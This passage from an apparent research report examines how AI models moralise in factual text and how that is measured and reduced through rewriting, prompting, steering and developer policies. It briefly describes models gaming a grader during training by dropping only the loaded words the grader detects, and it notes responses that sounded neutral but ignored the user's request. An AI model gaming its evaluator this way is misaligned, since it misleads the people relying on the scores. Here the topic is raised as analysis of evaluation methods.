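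A simple, direct test of unrequested moralising would be to ask models factual questions on morally sensitive subjects, such as how payday loans work or what happens at a bullfight, and have people mark every sentence that judges someone. Researchers would also need human experts to answer the same questions, to show how much judgement is normal.

### Models grading models

Most of the large-scale figures in this section depend on one model grading another's text. Earlier sections showed that models often label descriptive passages as moralising, and that their bias ratings agree more with each other than with people's. Such a grader can mistake plain description for evaluation or miss an implied judgment.

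In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues had nine models write faithful summaries of 1,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries, and its labels matched the original articles' labels only 38% to 44% of the time. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models tend towards centrist framing.

But Gemini had also labelled full articles in a separate test, with a kappa of 0.205. With three equally common labels, that means about 47% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini did almost as badly on the original articles as on the summaries, so the low match rate for faithful summaries is weak evidence that the summaries lost any slant.

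Adding a grader model from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's public repository for the test, reports a kappa of only 0.55 between the two models. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because most pairs are even-handed. If each grader called 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56.

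The two graders also sometimes applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

Agreement can also come from a shared blind spot. The labelling experiment described earlier found that Americans feel warmer towards "undocumented immigrants" than towards "illegal aliens". If a model treats the first phrase as neutral, it will use it when writing and not flag it when grading. Models trained on similar text may share that preference, so a grader from another company might not flag it either. OpenAI's test is especially vulnerable to this problem because GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested.

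Training on the scores could make them less reliable. OpenAI describes its evaluation as a way to train models as well as test them, and a model trained to satisfy a grader learns to avoid what that grader detects. If the grader detects "heartless" but misses "managed to offer only 35 beds", training could remove the first and leave the second, and the score would improve more than the writing.

Human checks are the main safeguard, and they have been limited. FIFO's experts labelled 320 summaries from 27 systems, or about 12 per system, which is too few to show whether the jury treats some systems differently. Xia and colleagues checked their ratings of slant and tone on 100 texts. OpenAI checked its grader against its own reference answers, and its post gives no figure for agreement with human raters.

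Researchers could check the grader with less work by using minimal pairs. They would take answers that people have judged neutral, insert one loaded word or remove one inconvenient fact, and count how often the grader detects the change. They could run the test separately on each system's prose, so that the grader's errors on one model's style would not distort the comparison with another.

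## Can a model mark, remove or adjust evaluation when asked?

An editor who finds "tore down" in a report on the park clearance can ask a model for three things. The model can mark the phrase and leave the decision to the editor. It can rewrite the sentence to remove the judgement but keep the facts (neutral rewriting). Or it can make the judgement stronger, weaker or favourable to the other side without changing the facts. A model may do one of these well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

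| Request | What success requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Flag every evaluative phrase and nothing else | Flagging "complaints", which only reports what neighbours filed |
| Rewrite | Remove the evaluation, keep every fact, add nothing | Writing "removed some tents", which loses the number |
| Adjust | Change the judgement as far as the user asked and leave the facts alone | Writing "destroyed 60 tents" when nobody knows whether the tents survived |

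A prompt can state the standard for rewriting quite precisely. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how AI peer reviewers respond to writing style, used a prompt that required scientific text to be reworded without adding or removing content. Statements about earlier research also had to stay equally certain. This last rule matters because "police may have damaged the tents" and "police damaged the tents" are different claims.

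It can be hard to tell whether a rewrite has kept the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished claims from academic papers, which shifted the scores automated fact-checkers gave them. Annotators agreed that few claims had changed in meaning but disagreed about which ones.

### The loaded park report, step by step

The loaded version reads: "Police tore down 60 tents in a park where about 80 people lived. The city offered 35 shelter beds. Neighbours had filed 140 complaints. The temperature that night was below freezing."

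1. **Mark.** The phrase to mark is "tore down". A model might also mark "lived", since a critic of the camp would probably write "camped", and an editor could reasonably accept or reject that suggestion.
2. **Rewrite.** "Police removed 60 tents from a park where about 80 people lived." The other three sentences stay as they are.
3. **Check.** List the facts in the loaded version and look for each one in the rewrite.

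| Fact in the loaded version | Still in the rewrite? |
|---|---|
| Police took the action | Yes |
| There were 60 tents | Yes |
| About 80 people lived in the park | Yes |
| The city offered 35 beds | Yes |
| Neighbours had filed 140 complaints | Yes |
| It was below freezing that night | Yes |
| Officers handled the tents roughly, and perhaps ripped them | No |

The last row is a failure if the reporter saw officers ripping canvas, because "removed" would then delete a fact as well as the writer's disapproval, and the residents might need that fact to claim compensation. "Police pulled down 60 tents, ripping several" would keep that fact. But the loaded text alone doesn't show whether any tents were ripped, so a model that has nothing else should use the plain verb and ask the writer about damage.

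A rewrite can also add claims. "Police cleared 60 tents from an illegal encampment" removes "tore down" but adds a legal claim that is not in the original.

Changing the strength of an evaluation can also change the factual claim. "Took down" is milder than "tore down", but the obvious stronger verbs, such as "destroyed" and "wrecked", imply more damage to the tents. A model can avoid this by putting the judgement in a separate word, as in "police wrongly removed 60 tents". This makes the condemnation of the police more explicit than "tore down" does, without adding a claim about the tents.

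### Training on Wikipedia's corrections

Research on neutral rewriting grew quickly after Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues published about 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). Each pair contains a sentence that an editor changed to make it more neutral and the editor's new version. The researchers searched 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019 and discarded those that fixed grammar, added references or changed more than half of the words.

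They then trained two systems on the pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. One works in two steps. First, a detector built on BERT estimates the probability that each word is biased. Then a second network rewrites the sentence. To push this network harder to change words that are more likely to be biased, the system multiplies a fixed list of numbers by each word's probability and adds the result to the network's internal representation of that word.

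On 1,000 test sentences, this system produced exactly the editor's version 45.8% of the time. Exact matching is a strict test, because many sentences have several good neutral versions. A program that only deleted the word the detector had picked out matched the editor 38.2% of the time, so most of the system's success came from finding the word and little from writing a replacement.

People also rated how much each version reduced bias and changed the meaning. The editors' versions reduced bias the most, and the two-step system came second. The editors also changed the meaning more than either new system did. Deleting the detected word changed the meaning about as much as the editors' corrections did but reduced bias less.

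Some of the editors' own corrections show how removing bias can change the meaning:

- "Books revealing a vast world conspiracy" became "books alleging a vast world conspiracy". This removes the writer's endorsement and keeps the rest.
- "Go is the deepest game in the world" became "one of the deepest games", which is still praise.
- A video game's gameplay went from "pilfered from" another game to "based on" it. "Pilfered" is an insult, but it also alleges copying without permission, and a reader of the new version would never learn of the allegation.

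The pairs also include changes that have little to do with evaluation, such as replacing "mankind" with "humanity". A model trained on all of them learns Wikipedia's house style as well as how to remove a judgement.

### GPT-4 compared with Wikipedia's editors

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether general-purpose models could do this work without special training. They first asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to tell biased sentences from editors' corrected versions, in an even mix. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models relied heavily on single subjective words. For example, they flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement called Obama a hypocrite, although the judgement was the advertisement's.

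GPT-4 did better when it only had to correct sentences that editors had already flagged. It rewrote 200 of them under each of four sets of instructions. In two of these, it critiqued each sentence before revising it. In the table, recall is the share of words removed by the editor that GPT-4 also removed, and precision is the share of words removed by GPT-4 that the editor also removed.

| Instructions | Recall | Precision |
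|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Rewrite, changing only what is necessary | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Critique, then rewrite | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Critique, then rewrite, changing only what is necessary | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Averaged over all four, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Not counting very common words such as "the", it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed.

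Some of GPT-4's extra changes did harm. One sentence began with "unfortunately" and said that people in Java rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor changed only "unfortunately". After a critique, GPT-4 wrote that the language was "less common", "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which left out that people find it old-fashioned. In another sentence, the editor deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, while GPT-4 added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

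Low precision isn't always a fault, since the benchmark is a single editor's decision. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that GPT-4 sometimes applied the policy more faithfully than the editor did. In one of their examples, the original text said a clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". In a less convincing example, GPT-4 replaced a wrestler's "gimmick" with "persona", but "gimmick" is wrestling fans' ordinary word for a performer's character, and the editor may have known that.

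In a blind comparison, 147 Americans judged GPT-4's rewrites more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. GPT-4 also tidied the grammar, and the added fluency may have influenced the judgments of neutrality. No Wikipedia editors rated the rewrites, so the study compares what readers preferred with what editors had done. A panel of editors might have accepted many of GPT-4's changes.

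### Giving the model the rules

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), a successor study, used newer models and more contentious material. Its 107 disputed sentences came from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors argue about neutrality. The researchers had a language model break the neutrality policy into more than 100 rules, each with a condition and an action, and varied how much of the policy the rewriting model received. Another language model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem and rated how well it preserved the content on a scale of 1 to 5.

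| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4: fixed | DeepSeek-V4: content preserved | Qwen3-30B: fixed | Qwen3-30B: content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| 20 policy passages on similar topics | 60.8% | 4.44 | 53.3% | 3.80 |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only the rules that apply to the sentence | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

The policy roughly doubled DeepSeek-V4's success. Without it, Qwen3-30B seems to have left most sentences nearly unchanged. Picking out the applicable rules raised the number of sentences DeepSeek-V4 fixed from 68 to 73, but that difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

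Ashkinaze and colleagues found that supplying the policy made no significant difference, but their models had to determine whether a sentence broke it. In the newer test, an editor had already complained. Rules seem to help more when the model is told that something needs fixing.

With every version of the policy, both models fixed more sentences but preserved less content than they did with no policy. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a one-sided claim is part of a sentence's content and a good rewrite has to change it. Two people checked 40 cases and ranked the main methods in the same order as the model judge did. Even in the best condition, about a third of the disputed sentences remained unfixed.

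### Tools that mark and rewrite together

In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to mark biased phrases, explain each one and suggest a replacement. They tested both on 350 news samples, half of them biased.

| | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biased words marked | 85% | 71% |
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
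| Leaving unbiased text alone (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The smaller model marked more of the biased words but interfered more with unbiased text. The evaluation doesn't include the share of marked words that were actually biased, and a model that marked every word would score 100% on the first row. The fabrication figure is the most worrying for a newsroom because readers can spot a leftover loaded word but not an invented fact. GPT-4o-mini scored the models on several of these measures, including how well they left unbiased text alone.

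Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), in *AutoJourn*, describe a website that writes news articles with GPT-4o, highlights biased sentences and offers neutral versions. A model trained on Wikipedia's corrections rewrites each sentence, and a GPT model tries again if the result is still too biased. Together, the two models cut the detector's bias scores by 91.5%, compared with 84.7% for the first model alone.

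That figure probably flatters the system, because it measures only how far the rewrites satisfied one detector.

### Asking a chatbot for a neutral answer

Most people who want less evaluation will ask for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether asking works for political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics, two models at a time, making 180,126 judgements in total.

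Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left by default. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives an average slant of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with negative scores indicating a slant towards the Democrats. People saw o3 as leaning left on 27 of the 30 topics and Gemini on six.

The researchers then added a short instruction to be neutral. People saw significantly less left-leaning slant in the new answers, Republicans especially, and were more satisfied with them.

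The change in wording helps to explain why. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Asked whether the US should abolish the death penalty, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both positions. So the instruction worked at least partly by adding material, whereas a Wikipedia editor mostly deletes it.

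An answer that people perceive as neutral can still contain evaluation. "Both sides make serious arguments about the clearance" judges the arguments, but most readers would probably consider it neutral. An answer can also seem neutral because its readers share its assumptions. Hall makes the related point that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. The study's questions asked for verdicts, so it provides little evidence about whether the same instruction would remove "tore down" from a factual summary.

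*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the same team's later results, covers models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. They may prefer neutrality, or they may be less likely to call an answer slanted when they think it is good.

Instructions that don't mention neutrality can matter as much. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeats a Washington Post test in which Claude Opus 4.8 often gave only left-leaning arguments. With the newspaper's set-up, 38.0% of its answers were one-sided in this way. The share fell to 16.7% when a word limit was removed and to 9.3% when the whole system prompt was removed. A short answer has less room for a second side, so a user who asks for brevity may get selective emphasis without wanting it.

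### Examples, critics and training

Showing a model examples of what counts as biased has mixed results. Labelled examples greatly reduced GPT-4o-mini's false alarms in the CheckThat! competition. When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 ten examples of editors' decisions, the share of sentences it classified as biased fell from 83% to 59%, but its accuracy barely improved. They used examples only for detection, so their results don't show whether examples would have limited GPT-4's rewriting.

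A critique before the rewrite makes a model more thorough but less restrained. In the GPT-4 experiment, it raised recall from 0.77 to 0.89 and lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. Adding a critique could suit a first draft that a person will check, but it is a poor choice for text that someone will publish without reading.

GPT-4 was its own critic there. A different model would judge neutrality differently, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) illustrates. Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral used the same definition of neutrality to rate texts from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. All four agreed on the rating for 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia ones. Their ratings were usually within one point of each other, so the models would probably agree on obvious cases and differ on borderline ones, where a critic is most needed.

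Fine-tuning can train a model to leave out evaluation without being asked. Pryzant and colleagues did this for single sentences. Anthropic uses a broader version when it trains Claude on written character traits, one of which is to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change their mindset. Such a trait could reduce unrequested judgements in all conversations, including those where the user would have welcomed one.

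### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, and leaves both the prompt and the trained model as they are. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives a simple recipe:

1. Run neutral and biased examples through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average for the biased examples from the average for the neutral ones. The result, *v*, is a direction that leads from biased to neutral.
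3. As the model writes, replace each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of the thousands in a real layer, and they averaged (3, 1) for neutral text and (1, 1) for biased text. The difference, *v*, is (2, 0), so a strength of 0.5 adds 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second. The two-step Wikipedia system from 2019 worked similarly, but it made larger changes at words it rated as more likely to be biased, while this method changes the activations for everything the model writes.

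Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering to reduce political slant in models with 7 billion parameters. Their best method halved slant on social issues but reduced economic slant by less than 5%. They measured social slant by counting progressive words ("equality", "rights", "fair") and conservative words ("traditional", "moral", "heritage"), then dividing the difference between the two counts by their total. "The court ruled on the tenants' rights" would therefore get the most progressive score possible, although it takes no side. Halving such a score may only mean that the model used different words.

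Steering can also damage the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers a range of behaviours, steered answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted ones scored about 80 and 88. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When steering successfully added a topic, the text became less fluent, partly because the models repeated themselves. Steering was also far less effective on models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as chatbots.

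In the same comparison, prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a topic but worse at removing toxic language. Toxicity is different from evaluation, and the models were small. Still, a model's success at making text more judgemental on request would be weak evidence that it can make text less so.

Results from a larger model are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning individual features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. According to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary of that work, steering with a "neutrality" feature reduced social bias on nine dimensions without harming the text, though steering sometimes had unintended effects elsewhere. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't access the activations,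 so a prompt is their practical option.

### Turning the strength up or down

Steering looks like a natural way to adjust the strength of a judgement because α can take any value. Most of the evidence concerns emotion or sentiment. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text that researchers had steered towards particular emotions. Moderate steering reliably increased the intended emotion and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise.

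*SENSESHIFT* (2026) treats sentiment as a continuous scale, so a user could ask for "slightly negative" rather than just "negative". For comparison, it also adapts steering to this task by setting the steering strength according to the target sentiment.

Prompting may work as well as steering. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) compared the two for controlling properties of summaries, including sentiment. Steering gave stronger control in small models, but the two were about equal in larger ones, and prompting barely affected text quality.

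None of these experiments settles whether a model can adjust a moral judgement while keeping the facts fixed, because a text can become sadder or more negative without blaming anyone. To test this properly, researchers could ask a model for the park report at several strengths of criticism, have people rank the versions by how harsh the judgement of the city is, and check each version against the same list of facts.

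### Can a model mark evaluation in its own writing?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. AutoJourn marks biased sentences in articles by GPT-4o, but a separate classifier does the marking. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade answers, including the model's own, but it scored whole answers and did not mark phrases.

The Stanford results give some reason for doubt. Grimmer told Fox Business that models produced more neutral answers when asked, but couldn't assess bias as the human respondents could. *AI's Political Architecture* likewise reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. A model can therefore follow a request for neutrality even if it can't reliably identify which of its answers needed it.

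Marking evaluative phrases could be harder for a model in its own text than in someone else's, because it might not have written a phrase it recognised as loaded. But a model that writes "tore down" while summarising may well catch the phrase when marking is its only task. Researchers could test this by having two models answer the same factual questions and asking people to mark the evaluative phrases in the answers. Each model would then mark both sets of answers in a fresh conversation, without being told who wrote them. If each model missed more of these phrases in its own answers than the other model did, editors would have a good reason to use different models for writing and marking.

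## Should neutral wording be a model's default?

Few people who ask a chatbot about the park clearance will say how they want the answer worded, so the model's default determines whether they read "removed" or "tore down". Developers choose that default, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published the rules they want their models to follow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On sensitive or controversial topics, OpenAI generally wants the model to avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should usually give the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery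 should be legal, the model should clearly say they are wrong.

OpenAI rejects "false neutrality" on questions with only one reasonable answer. A user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should get a yes, without a preamble about differing perspectives.

The sample answers illustrate the standard. If a user asks what a jirga is, the model can explain that it is a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that critics say some of its rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The model should present this criticism as other people's view and should not add that modern courts ought to replace jirgas.

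The samples allow approval more readily than criticism. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the recommended answer begins "Absolutely!" and calls celebrating "a meaningful way to honor history", an evaluative claim that some Americans would dispute. The answer suits someone who wants reassurance, but as a default, this imbalance will tend to make a model endorse whatever the user already does.

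Developers and users can explicitly override the objectivity rule. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its view gets an argument against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the developer's instruction.

These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the objectivity rule in either update, though both entries mention unspecified minor edits. The August update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which should help with loaded questions such as "When will the city stop neglecting the people in the park?"

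Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should by default use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones "where possible", and avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change such defaults. For example, a debate-practice app could turn off balanced perspectives.

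Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, they aim for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. The words "where possible" similarly imply that neutral vocabulary isn't always available, but they don't specify which term Claude should choose when every option favours one side.

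### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US executive order of July 2025 on "woke" AI set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

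The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has been writing contract terms for AI in 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies objected in August to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA issued its clause around the start of October, after making some of the changes commenters had requested. It used a deviation, which lets agencies depart from the standard purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies could use the clause immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives October 19 as the effective date. The law firm Wiley calls the language final in *GSA Releases Final Language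 of AI Contract Clause*, but formal rulemaking could still change it. Later in October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent its buyers a memo supporting both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

A government purchasing rule gives companies a strong reason to look for unwanted moral evaluation in what their models write. It also gives the government a say in which judgements count as ideological, and a later administration could decide differently.

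### How closely do models follow the Model Spec?

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts that cover every part of the Model Spec concerned with text. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Older models were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since training them.

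The results provide little evidence about neutral wording. The test has fewer than three prompts for each of its 225 requirements, and with three prompts a model can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on a requirement. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view and don't give a separate score for avoiding subjective terms. The model used as the grader also got the highest score, although people checked the grading criteria against sample answers they had labelled themselves, which is a useful safeguard. OpenAI's political bias test comes closer to measuring wording.

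### Why leave the judgement to the reader?

Someone who asks what happened in the park hasn't asked for a moral judgment of it. A loaded word gives them a judgment without the reasons for it, so they can't check whether those reasons are good. OpenAI writes that the aim is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy, and counts selective emphasis and omission among the ways a model could improperly steer people.

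OpenAI makes a related argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It wants its models to follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently.

A model's large audience gives developers another reason to default to neutral wording. If 500,000 people ask their friends about the clearance, the friends' slants will partly cancel out, but if they all ask the same model, its slant will push them in one direction. Loaded wording that changed the mind of one reader in 50 would then change 10,000 minds the same way.

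A model's choice of wording could affect far more than questions about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. However, a neutral default applies at the same scale, so if the standard "neutral" term is misleading, every reader gets it.

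Neutral wording could also let people who disagree about politics rely on the same source. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) turns this idea into a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model's answer on a controversial topic should be considered fair to their perspective by the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage should be as high as possible. An answer that 70% of each side approve would beat one that 90% of one side and 60% of the other approve, even though the second has a higher average.

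Stray proposes this because other definitions fail. A model trained to leave people's beliefs unchanged would have to lie whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, since true statements can still mislead.

But readers can approve of an answer that misleads them. Suppose the city, with its critics' support, had closed a psychiatric ward where many of the park's residents used to live. Neither camp would enjoy reading about the ward, so an answer that left it out might win high and equal approval. Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and they want Claude to actually be fair. Actual fairness rules out winning approval by omission, but a survey of readers can't test for it. Someone running the survey would also have to decide which groups count as sides.

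### Euphemism and false balance

Wording with no loaded terms can still be a euphemism, a mild expression for something unpleasant. If guards beat a prisoner to death, "the prisoner died after an interaction with guards" hides what they did. Defenders of neutral wording can reply that the fault is vagueness, and that "guards beat the prisoner to death" is just as neutral and far more informative. This is a good reply when the model has the details. If its source contains only the finding that guards tortured the prisoner, "the inquiry found that guards tortured the prisoner" is usually better than "treated the prisoner harshly", which could mean that they shouted.

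A flat tone might mislead readers even when the facts are complete. People tend to use strong words for terrible events, so a reader might infer from a calm account of an atrocity that the writer considers it routine. This objection holds only if readers do react this way.

False balance means giving two positions similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. If 95 of 100 engineers consider a dam safe and an answer quotes one engineer from each side, readers may think the profession is evenly split. OpenAI tries to prevent this by asking its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. An answer about the dam would then report that 95 of the engineers consider it safe and 5 do not.

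The rule is less helpful for moral questions, because evidence settles fewer of them and the rule has to rely more on which views are widely accepted. In 1800, slavery had many respected defenders, so a model following the rule might have presented it as a question on which reasonable people differ. OpenAI's exception for slavery reflects a consensus that came later, and the current exceptions may leave out a practice that people will eventually condemn just as widely.

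This is a serious objection to neutrality, but it doesn't show that a more opinionated model would do better. A model trained on the writing of 1800 and encouraged to give verdicts might well have defended slavery, while a neutral one would at least have explained the abolitionists' case. The example supports opinionated models only if there is separate evidence that their moral judgement would be better than that of the society whose writing they were trained on.

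### Labelling the judgement and giving its grounds

A model can also include its evaluation but separate it from the facts. It would describe the clearance in plain words and then add, "I think the city should have waited, because 45 people had no bed available on a freezing night. The main argument against waiting is that neighbours had filed 140 complaints."

A reader who disagrees can discard the assessment and keep the facts. Stating the grounds also makes the assessment easier to correct. If 20 of the residents had already found rooms elsewhere, only 25 people would have lacked a bed, and the argument would be weaker.

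Both companies' documents offer some support for labelling. On subjective questions, OpenAI lets the model state its interpretation and assumptions and give a rationale. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude may be manipulating someone if it influences them in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, and labelling a judgement discloses the influence. OpenAI's affirmative-action example would fail a strict labelling rule because the user can see that the answer is an opinion, but not that a developer chose it.

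Labelling moral judgements has drawbacks too. A label may make the rest of the answer look neutral even if the model selected the facts to support its verdict. And a user who wanted only the number of tents still gets an opinion, so labelling addresses hidden influence but not unwanted moralising. It suits requests for an evaluation better than requests for facts.

The table shows what each policy might produce in four difficult cases. The wording and the people are invented.

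| Case | Neutral wording | Evaluation without a label | Labelled judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, before a trial | "Police have charged Reed with murdering Cole." | "Reed murdered Cole." | "Police have charged Reed with murder. In my view, the video makes guilt likely." |
| Killing, after a conviction | "The court convicted Reed of murder." | "Reed is a monster." | "The court convicted Reed of murder. I think the sentence was too short, given the planning involved." |
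| Disputed territory | "The Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" | "The Falklands, which Argentina covets" | "The Falklands, or Malvinas in Argentina. I use the first name because the islanders do." |
| Request for advice | "Here are the arguments for and against refusing the order." | "Only a coward would obey." | "I would refuse, because 45 people have no bed on offer. You could lose your job." |

### "Murder" before and after a verdict

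A model that writes "Reed murdered Cole" before the trial condemns Reed and also asserts that the killing was intentional and unlawful, which no court has decided. If Reed denies having been there, even "Reed killed Cole" presents a disputed claim as fact. Labelling the claim as opinion doesn't solve this problem, because an opinion about Reed's guilt could still damage his reputation or influence a juror, even if the model gives its reasons.

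After the conviction, the risk is instead that "killing" leaves out the court's finding. A rule against subjective terms doesn't require replacing "murder" with "killing" here, because "the court convicted Reed of murder" reports a finding and gives its source.

Cases in which the courts failed are harder. In 1955, a Mississippi jury acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men later told a magazine that they had killed him. A model that used the word "murder" only after a conviction would never apply it to his death, although the known facts clearly fit the word. It would be better to base the wording on the evidence, but then the model has to judge when the evidence is clear enough. It should also mention the acquittal, so that readers don't assume the men were convicted.

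### Disputed names

"Falklands" and "Malvinas" refer to the same islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims. No record could show that only one name is correct. United Nations documents use "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)", which includes both but puts one in brackets. A model could instead follow the user's language, since "Malvinas" is the ordinary name in Spanish, or follow the islanders, who say "Falklands". Each rule is reasonable, but following the islanders gives weight to their wishes, and how much those should count is part of the dispute. Stray's standard would at least offer a way to choose, by asking British and Argentine readers which form they consider fair.

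Different names for the same war or massacre often convey different facts. The Russian government called its 2022 attack on Ukraine a "special military operation". "Invasion" sounds harsher, but it also means that troops entered another country by force, which is true. A compromise between the two terms would make a model's answer less accurate and no fairer.

OpenAI's sample answer about Tiananmen Square sensibly refers to the 1989 "protests and massacre" and adds that the events are also known as the June Fourth Incident. "Massacre" is a condemning word, but it also conveys that many people died violently, which "incident" does not. So in practice OpenAI's idea of objectivity allows a harsh word when the facts support it.

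### A user who wants a judgement

Suppose a city employee has orders to help clear the park on a freezing night and asks a chatbot whether to refuse. Respect for the employee's judgement is a weaker reason for the chatbot to stay silent here, because the employee has asked for another view and can still reject it.

In OpenAI's samples, a direct request for an opinion doesn't always override the neutral default. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the model should reply that only the user can decide, and ask what has changed. The reply "Honestly? Yes" breaks the rules because it answers the question for the user. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinions on the matter. But when a user shares a haiku and asks what the model thinks, it should give its opinion.

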